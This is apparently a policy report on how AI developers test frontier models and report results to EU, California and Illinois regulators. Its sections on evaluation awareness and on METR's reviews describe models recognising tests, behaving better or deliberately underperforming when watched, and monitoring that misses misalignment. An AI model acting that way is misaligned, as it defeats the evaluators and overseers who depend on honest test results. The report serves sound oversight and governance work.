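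A 1% success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. The true rate may be far below 1%, but the test can't show that. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is at most 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

Few teams can run that many realistic attacks, so a developer also needs to limit how often attackers can try. If it reliably bans users after 20 failed jailbreaks, an attacker with one account and a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban. That is too high when success means getting help with a weapon, and attackers can open more accounts. The developer would have to combine the limit with stronger safeguards and test both.

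These calculations fail if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 300 jailbreaks are 30 rewordings of each of 10 ideas. If the model resists one version of an idea, it will probably resist the others, so the extra rewordings add little information. A common approximation is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions per idea and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. A fault in the test equipment would be worse, because it could make all 300 attempts fail for the same reason.

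Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, so testers learn little from 300 ordinary requests about how the model will respond to a clever prompt that spreads online after release.

The model may also change during the test. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using an identifier that OpenAI supplies to show which configuration answered. None of the names reliably led to a single configuration, including dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. Many such changes may have no effect on safety, but an outside tester can't easily tell. A developer should run its core tests on a frozen copy of the model and its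 safeguards.

### When a model recognises a test

The problem Apollo Research encountered with Claude 4.6 was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, such as a remark that the scenario seems artificial. They can also show the model records of tests and of real use and see whether it can tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a tool built with contributors from the UK's AISI, uses this second method to measure how reliably each model recognises tests and how recognisable each benchmark is. Its records include evaluations from the system cards of current frontier models. A developer could use it to find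 the tests that most need rebuilding.

These methods measure different things. A model may be good at detecting tests when asked but never do so unprompted, or it may detect a test and behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found at least three traits that were only weakly related. Only one of the 15 correlations it examined was statistically significant. A system card that gives a single rate of awareness should therefore explain how the developer measured it.

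A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test but recognises 240 of them as tests. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 60 runs are informative about ordinary use, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to 5%. Even 5% may be too low, because the most tempting scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, so the 60 unrecognised runs may be the ones that offered the least temptation. If the model recognises every run, even a perfect result can't put an upper bound on how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

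Evaluators can try to alter the model or the test so that the model thinks less about being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that reducing the overall rate of such thoughts is an unreliable goal, because the model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. The paper found that models were more likely to comply with a request if they treated it as a test of their capabilities. A model that suspects a safety test may instead refuse more often than usual. Removing both beliefs at once could raise or lower the refusal rate, and the change wouldn't show whether the test had become more accurate. The paper recommends that evaluators report how often the model holds each belief.

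More realistic tests are another partial remedy. Emmerson and colleagues' work settings include invented documents and past conversations, partly to make the tests harder to recognise. But another language model wrote them, and a model under test might notice that. Developers could base scenarios on real use, with private details removed, and compare runs where the model shows signs of recognising the test with runs where it doesn't. If it behaves much better when it shows these signs, the developer should not rely on the average across all runs. If there is no difference, the result is more credible, although the model may have recognised some tests without showing it.

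### Quick tests and trials with people

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or hack a computer: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. An automated test can finish in hours, and a developer can repeat it on every version. Red-teamers can show that a dangerous result is possible, but only the trials measure how often ordinary people would achieve it.

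Trials on computers and in laboratories have given very different impressions of the danger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Novices with AI models did better than those with only the internet, and better than experts. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and many answers from one person aren't independent results.

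Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

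The models may still have helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be as high as 17%. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

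The gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results has several possible causes. Novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to describe in words.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right fragments, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many had also requested wrong fragments, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. The success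 rate at the practical work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), although the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in general. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a developer shouldn't cite the 2025 result as evidence that a current model is safe.

Developers can also conclude too much from a small trial. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports comparing its model Beam with Kimi K3 by having novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report acknowledges that the trial was small, had an extreme outlier and found no statistically significant difference, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can show only whether one helps more than the other, and both might help a great deal. Reflection could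 justifiably conclude only that the trial was too small to tell whether one model helped more.

It is better to base the decision on the upper end of the interval. A developer could decide in advance to add safeguards unless the trial rules out a doubling of success. Hong and colleagues' result would not meet that standard, because the interval extends to 2.62. A tiny trial would have an even wider interval and would almost never meet it, so the developer would have no reason to keep the trial small. Amazon's rule instead counts help only if it is statistically significant, so a smaller study would have been less likely to find any.

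The main obstacle to larger trials, according to METR (2026), is finding talented staff, especially people to run the operations. A team of four worked on the laboratory trial for more than a year. Cost is a lesser obstacle. METR puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Timing is also a problem, because companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and a developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

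METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests. Suppose two models score 50% and 70% on a laboratory benchmark, and a trial finds that neither doubles novices' success. A new model that scores 65% probably needs no trial of its own, provided the benchmark has tracked real results so far. A model that scores 90% is outside the range the trial covered, so the developer should add safeguards until the next trial. MATS's *Active Site*, a call for research fellows, proposes a related project, in which the organisation behind the laboratory trial wants to combine that trial's results with those of a 2026 study to predict how the same people would have done with a different model.

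METR's plan assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. That is possible for a model that customers use through the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall it, so the trial would have to come before release.

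## Keep one record and write each filing from it

A developer may have to report the same core test to the AI Office, to the public in three states and to an auditor. Separate write-ups can contradict each other, so it is safer to write up each test once, in an internal record, and draft every filing from that record.

### What the record holds

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to what an entry needs. It is a reporting standard developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria concern the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, results, comparisons with people, and interpretation. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, but most of its criteria would suit a hacking test too.

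Each criterion has a minimum and a standard for full credit. For the model version, a developer meets the minimum by stating whether it tested the version it released and which safeguards were on. A developer that tested only an earlier version gets full credit by also estimating how much the two versions differ in ability.

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. Readers would at least have enough information to see that the test was poor.

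The record should include the model's results both with and without safeguards. A version without safeguards should show the most ability, but McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards on two tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. A team that recorded only the results without safeguards would miss those higher scores.

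The table shows an entry for an invented test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim tested** | The model can't solve problems in laboratory work as well as a specialist |
| **Model version** | Saved on 3 March; the released version had two more weeks of training |
| **Safeguards** | Most refusal training removed, filters off |
| **Elicitation** | Web search, 20 minutes per question, best of four prompts tried on separate practice questions |
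| **Trials** | 120 questions, five runs |
| **Raw results** | 62% on average, counting refusals as correct; 56% counting them as wrong |
| **Comparison** | 12 virologists without web search scored 48% |
| **Uncertainty** | 95% interval from 53% to 71% |
| **Known weaknesses** | An AI model graded the answers and agreed with experts on 88 of 100; the team repeated only 40 questions on the released version, which got 27 right, compared with 25 for the tested version |
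| **Judged by** | The head of biological testing and two outside reviewers, one of whom thought the questions too easy |
| **Decision** | Treat the 60% threshold, set in January, as reached; add stricter filters before release |

The confidence interval uses the number of questions as its sample size. For a score of 62% on 120 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 120), or 9 percentage points. Treating the 600 answers from five runs as independent would give a margin of only 4 points, which is too narrow because repeated answers to the same question, like rewordings of one jailbreak, add little information.

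Lawyers may dislike the field for known weaknesses, because the AI Office can demand documents. But a developer whose staff knew about a problem and kept it out of the record would find it hard to argue later that a misleading public statement was an honest mistake.

### What each filing takes from it

| Document | What it takes from the record | Who reads it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
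| **EU Model Report** | Nearly every field, plus sample answers | AI Office | Normally every six months for the most capable models, and sooner if the case for release weakens |
| **EU Model Documentation Form** | The model's name and version, but little about risk tests | AI Office on request; firms that build on the model see part of it | When the facts about the model change |
| **State framework** | No results, but the record has to show that the developer kept the framework's promises | Public | After a yearly review, or when the developer changes its approach |
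| **State transparency report** | A summary of the results and of any outside evaluators' role | Public | When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model |

The Model Documentation Form is part of the Code's transparency chapter and applies to general-purpose models of any size. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, calls it an easy way to document what Article 53 requires. The form and the Model Report should take the version name from the same record, or the AI Office may not be able to tell whether they describe the same model.

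One document couldn't serve all four purposes, mainly because its readers are allowed to see different things. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and EU law protects what the Office receives.

California lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The permitted reasons don't include a promise of secrecy to a business partner, so a developer should check its contracts with outside evaluators before agreeing to keep their findings confidential.

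The documents are also updated at different times. Six months after a release, the AI Office may have a newer Model Report while the public transparency report still describes the model as it was at release. Both can be correct, as long as each has a date and a version.

Retention periods differ too. Signatories of the Code keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, whereas California requires a developer to keep for five years whatever it redacted. The simplest policy is to keep the whole record for the longer period, counted from the date the model goes on the market rather than the date of the test.

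### One entry, two filings

From the invented entry, the developer could write this passage for the EU Model Report:

> A version saved on 3 March, with most refusal training removed and filters off, averaged 62% over five runs of 120 questions (95% interval: 53% to 71%). We counted refusals as correct; counting them as wrong gives 56%. Twelve virologists without web search scored 48%. We treated our 60% threshold as reached. The released version had two more weeks of training. It answered 27 of 40 repeated questions correctly, compared with 25 for the tested version.

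For California's transparency report, it could write:

> We tested an earlier version of this model, without its usual safeguards, on problems that arise in laboratory work. It scored higher than specialists, but it could search the web and they could not. We therefore assume that the model could help a novice with such work, and we have added stricter filters. We are withholding the questions because they could help someone make a weapon.

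The public passage leaves out most of the numbers but keeps the two most important caveats, which concern the earlier version and the web search. It can omit how refusals were treated because the developer took the cautious view and acted on it. If the developer had counted refusals as wrong answers and reported that the model was below the threshold, the public would need to know how refusals were counted.

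### How filings go wrong

A common error is to write "we tested the model" in a filing, which readers will take to mean the released version. The 40 repeated questions suggest that two weeks of training made little difference, but they are too few to rule out a gain of several points. A team can prevent the misreading by requiring every filing to state which version was tested and comparing that version with the release notes on the day of publication.

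A caveat can also disappear in a summary. "The model outperforms virologists" is shorter than the sentence about web search and more likely to end up in a headline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format, but only a reader who knew the test well would have realised that it might hide a difference.

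The third error is a contradiction between filings. Suppose one drafter reports 62% to the AI Office and another, who counts a refusal as a failure to answer, reports 56% in New York. Both scores come from the same row, but only the first is above the 60% threshold. The record should therefore mark one score as official, and any filing that gives a different score should explain why.

Linking each number in a filing to its entry in the record also helps. If the team later finds that ten questions had wrong answer keys, it can list every filing that used the affected score. The team should add a dated correction and leave the old figure visible, because readers of the earlier filings will still have it.

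Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to meet. At least one report fully met eight of these, at least one partly met another eight, and none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions.

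The three companies also differed in what they omitted. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart of six tests, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the rest. Google's chart had compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed only that the new one was better than those. These reports predate STREAM and are a poor guide to current practice, but much of the information they lacked already existed. Google could have copied some of the expert scores from the benchmarks' own papers.

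### How developers arrange their documents

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template developers can use for the framework, and it follows the Code's safety chapter. In November 2025 METR added what SB 53 requires, including a section on reports about internal use. A key shows whether a passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither, so a developer can find the passages to revise when one law changes.

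Under the template, developers run lighter tests each time effective computation doubles, after each phase of later training, and before they give the model new tools. But METR warns that it doesn't consider the template state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Since the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, a developer that only filled in the template would probably not meet that requirement.

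Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its own safety policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company addresses additional or different legal requirements in separate documents. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without California's figures for casualties and damage.

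Under the policy, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models and some internal ones, and give the company's judgment on whether the benefits justify the risks. Each has a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, which guards well against stale versions. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report, and at least 200 employees see it without redactions. A Risk Report can't replace a transparency report, because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release.

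OpenAI also has two main documents, but they are more alike. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework for California and the public summary of its framework for the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons is worded almost identically in both, so a test result should lead to the same conclusion under either document.

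Combining the laws in one text can hide differences between them. California counts both deaths and serious injuries towards its figure of 50 people, but OpenAI's definition of systemic risk mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities". The definition gives this as an example, so it doesn't exclude injuries, but an employee who relied on it could overlook a scenario with 10 deaths and 60 serious injuries. OpenAI also treats the EU Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, although the AI Office needs details that the public shouldn't see. In practice, the public may get a different text from the one the AI Office receives, because OpenAI publishes system cards as well.

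### Keeping the legal document apart from the policy

Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework lets a company be more ambitious in the policy. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in the legal framework, so its lawyers will want the framework to contain only what the company is sure it can do. In the voluntary policy, the company can set a goal it may miss, or define a risk more broadly than the law does. It can also revise the policy as the science changes without checking each sentence against several statutes.

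The drawback is that the enforceable document may influence decisions less than the voluntary one. This could happen with harmful manipulation. According to Anthropic, its compliance framework covers manipulation and hacking, but the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. METR's comparison of company policies likewise lists no manipulation category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes manipulation in its main safety policy.

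OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation, which the company's own policy leaves out. But it describes the approach as exploratory, defines no tiers and gives monitoring after release priority over testing before it. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, so unless the full version that the AI Office receives contains them, OpenAI does not meet that requirement.

This doesn't prove that either company ignores manipulation when deciding on a release, and both have to follow their legal frameworks. But a release team that works mainly from the voluntary policy could easily treat the legal framework as something to check afterwards.

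Separation also weakens one of the main benefits of SB 53. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition grew. This protection covers only commitments in the legal document. A company can still weaken its voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

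A developer can keep two documents and still avoid most of these problems if the record connects them. Each entry would list the threshold from each document and state whether the result reached it. If a score reaches the legal threshold but not the voluntary one, someone then has to explain the difference before the release rather than after a regulator asks.

### Disclosing judgment calls

Even in a complete record, a choice such as how to count refusals can look like a measurement. Martino Lena proposed in November 2026 that the next revision of the Code require developers to disclose such choices as choices. The AI Office would maintain a public list of the steps at which developers can't avoid a value judgment, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. For each step, a developer would report what it decided and on what principle. The Office could compare developers and question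 the ones that stand out, but it wouldn't tell developers what to decide.

Some of these decisions never appear in a test result. Martino Lena's examples include Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, a few days before the company committed to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but outsiders have no record of the reasons.

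The decision about when to stop testing can also change a result without anyone falsifying a number. Suppose jailbreaks succeed in 5% of attempts, and a team tests them in batches of 20. A single batch has a 36% chance of being clean, meaning that no jailbreak succeeds. If the team makes a small change that doesn't reduce the jailbreak rate after each failed batch, and stops at the first clean one, it has a 74% chance of getting a clean batch within three tries. A reader who sees only that batch can't tell whether any failed batches came before it. The record should therefore include the stopping rule, when the team set it, and every batch.

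The proposal's obvious weakness is that developers could answer with stock phrases, such as "we stopped when we judged the evidence sufficient". For some choices, the Office could also ask what the result would have been under the alternative. A developer that reports both 62% and 56%, for example, shows how much its treatment of refusals changes the result. This doesn't work for the decision to stop testing, because nobody knows what another month of tests would have found. For that decision, the developer can report only its stopping rule and whether it followed it.

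STREAM already calls for some of this information, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they seriously disagreed. In the invented entry, one reviewer thought the questions were too easy. If that reviewer was right, a score above the threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, and the developer should tell the AI Office about the disagreement even though it makes the developer's decision look more cautious.

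## Bring in outside evaluators and auditors

Officials who read a developer's filings rely on the developer's own account of its tests. Outsiders can check that account by testing the model themselves, by reviewing how the developer got from its results to a claim about risk, or by doing a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. A company can pass a compliance audit even if its tests are poor.

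### One hacking test, checked three ways

Suppose a developer's framework promises at least 20 attempts at a realistic network exercise before each release, and stronger safeguards if the model takes over the network even once. The developer stops each attempt after one million tokens. The model fails to take over the network in all 20 attempts, and the developer releases it.

A compliance auditor finds logs of 20 failed attempts dated before the release, a signed decision and a published summary, so the developer passes. An outside tester allows 20 million tokens per attempt, and the model takes over the network in 5 of 20 attempts. A reviewer who never uses the model reads the developer's logs, sees that the model was still making progress when most attempts ended, and concludes that the 20 failures don't support the claim that it can't take over a network.

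The auditor made no mistake, because the framework didn't say how long each attempt would last.

| Job | Question | What the outsider needs | What the outsider can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing the model** | What can the model do, or tend to do? | The model, computing power and time | Whether the developer acts on the result |
| **Reviewing the reasoning** | Do the results support the claim about risk? | The full record and answers from staff | Errors in results that the reviewer takes on trust |
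| **Auditing compliance** | Did the developer do what it had to do? | Logs, approvals and published documents | Whether the tests could have revealed a danger |

### What the laws require from outsiders

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exemptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a model that has already been through the Code's assessment. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

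Both exemptions leave room for abuse. The developer itself compares the new model with the older one, and if its tests miss the same ability in both, it will wrongly conclude that it needs no outside evaluators. A developer could also offer terms so poor in its public call, for example three days of access and a right to veto publication, that no good evaluator applies. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms of the call as well as the list of applicants.

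Illinois requires the third job. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, a company that doesn't can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report also describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking on them or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report,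 the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

The act limits this audit to Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries about internal use, although summaries by law firms describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole act. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met it unless the developer also commits to meeting it in its framework.

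Cooley expects AI audits to go beyond ordinary compliance checks and verify "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". The act's list of required contents for the report doesn't include this. But Section 10 also bans misleading statements, so an ambitious auditor could object to a reassuring public summary of those 20 short attempts. The developer could then invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that wants its auditor to catch such problems should promise something more specific in its framework, such as raising the token limit until the score stops improving.

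California and New York don't require audits. They only require developers to disclose their use of outside assessors, and a developer could truthfully write that it used none. The White House accord, as Anthropic describes it, lets companies choose between "auditors or evaluators", who may do quite different jobs.

### How thin access produces false reassurance

To make the Code's demand for "appropriate" access more precise, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They then propose three levels:

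| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Prompts and outputs ("black-box") | Minimal | Minor updates, or low systemic risk |
| **AL2** | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| **AL3** | All internals, and the ability to fine-tune the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

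Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match, in order, the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The AI Office is free to reject this interpretation. The last condition for AL3 is broader than it looks, since most pre-release tests that aren't formalities seem to meet it.

The main danger of limited access is a false negative, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has. Suppose a model could complete a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, but the version the evaluators get refuses nine requests in ten. That version will succeed in 3% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, evaluators who make 20 of them have a 54% chance of seeing no successes. With a version that never refuses, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

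Charnock and colleagues count access to a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests as black-box access, because evaluators can use it without seeing the model's internals. If evaluators report only that they had black-box access, readers can't tell whether refusals could have hidden one of the model's abilities.

Lack of time can have the same effect. If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on AISI's network exercise was 30%, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing it fail all three. AISI and Apollo Research each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, compared with the 20 business days the Code recommends.

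Evaluators can't easily tell when they are missing information. If the developer has software that doubles the model's score on hacking tasks and doesn't mention it, the evaluators may conclude that the model is much less capable than it is. They may also overestimate the model's abilities if the developer doesn't disclose that the model saw the test questions in training.

### METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning

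METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports are the best public examples of the second job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) was low in July. One of its eight main claims is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic can detect misalignment.

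METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers did not test the models, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its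 models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If Anthropic's conclusion is true mainly because the model's capability is low, a more capable model could make it false, even with the same safeguards. Someone who read only the conclusion might not realize this. A developer that receives such a review should set a date or capability level at which it will reconsider the conclusion.

An Illinois audit could easily miss all of this. The auditor would check that Anthropic had done the assessments its framework describes, and would see the withheld examples. But the auditor would ask whether the law allowed Anthropic to withhold them, and protecting cybersecurity is a permitted reason. Anthropic could pass on that point while the public still had too favourable a view of its monitoring.

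An earlier review found a similar weakness. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who work before release don't have that evidence, so they have to rely more on the tests.

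More access can change what reviewers conclude. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data to review another section of the August report, on the risk that models speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July, and missing an early warning matters even when the overall verdict is right.

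But the public could check less of that work. METR says in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

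In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, objects to relying on evaluators' judgment in this way. She argues that companies' safety claims are usually too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outsiders should focus on producing and publishing evidence. Other scientists could then disagree with an evaluator, and it would be harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Her argument applies best to loss of control, where researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk. It is weaker for biological weapons, because publishing the evidence could help an attacker.

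### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois act, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, as employers do in New York City's audits of hiring tools, and can choose a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

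*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of auditing arrangements at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules already required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

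Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

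The researchers introduced these changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But it shows that auditors with the same training can report very different results when the audited company no longer chooses and pays them.

A central pool would be the easiest of these changes to copy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, so legislators could raise those fees to cover audits too.

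Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified evaluators. Anthropic lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its outside evaluators, and SecureBio specialises in biology. A lottery to choose who tests models for biological weapons risk might have only one or two entrants, and they may already work for the developer. More firms could qualify for compliance audits, because the Illinois act lets an auditor hire technical experts on contract.

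Repeat checks work better for measurements and records than for judgments about overall risk. A second technician can measure the same chimney to check the first reading. A regulator could have a second evaluator rerun part of a capability test on a frozen copy of the model, or check whether the logs support an auditor's report. If the regulator rechecks a random fifth of an auditor's findings, an auditor who falsifies five of them has a 67% chance of getting caught. Nobody can remeasure a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low. For such judgments, a regulator could ask two reviewers to work separately and publish their disagreements.

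Social ties, as well as money, can bias an evaluator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared office that hosts some of them. It also receives free model access and tokens from the companies it evaluates. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

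These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They don't show that its findings were too lenient, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic on important points in its reviews this year. A reviewer can be useful without the power to stop a release, but then someone else needs that power. The EU's AI Office has some of that power, while the Illinois auditor only writes a report.

Anthropic has since improved the terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture.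 METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other developers could copy these terms without waiting for a law. The terms still don't make METR independent in Gyges's sense, because Anthropic could end the arrangement.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about security. Evaluators with grey-box access could work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a version that never refuses would be valuable to a criminal who stole access to it. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

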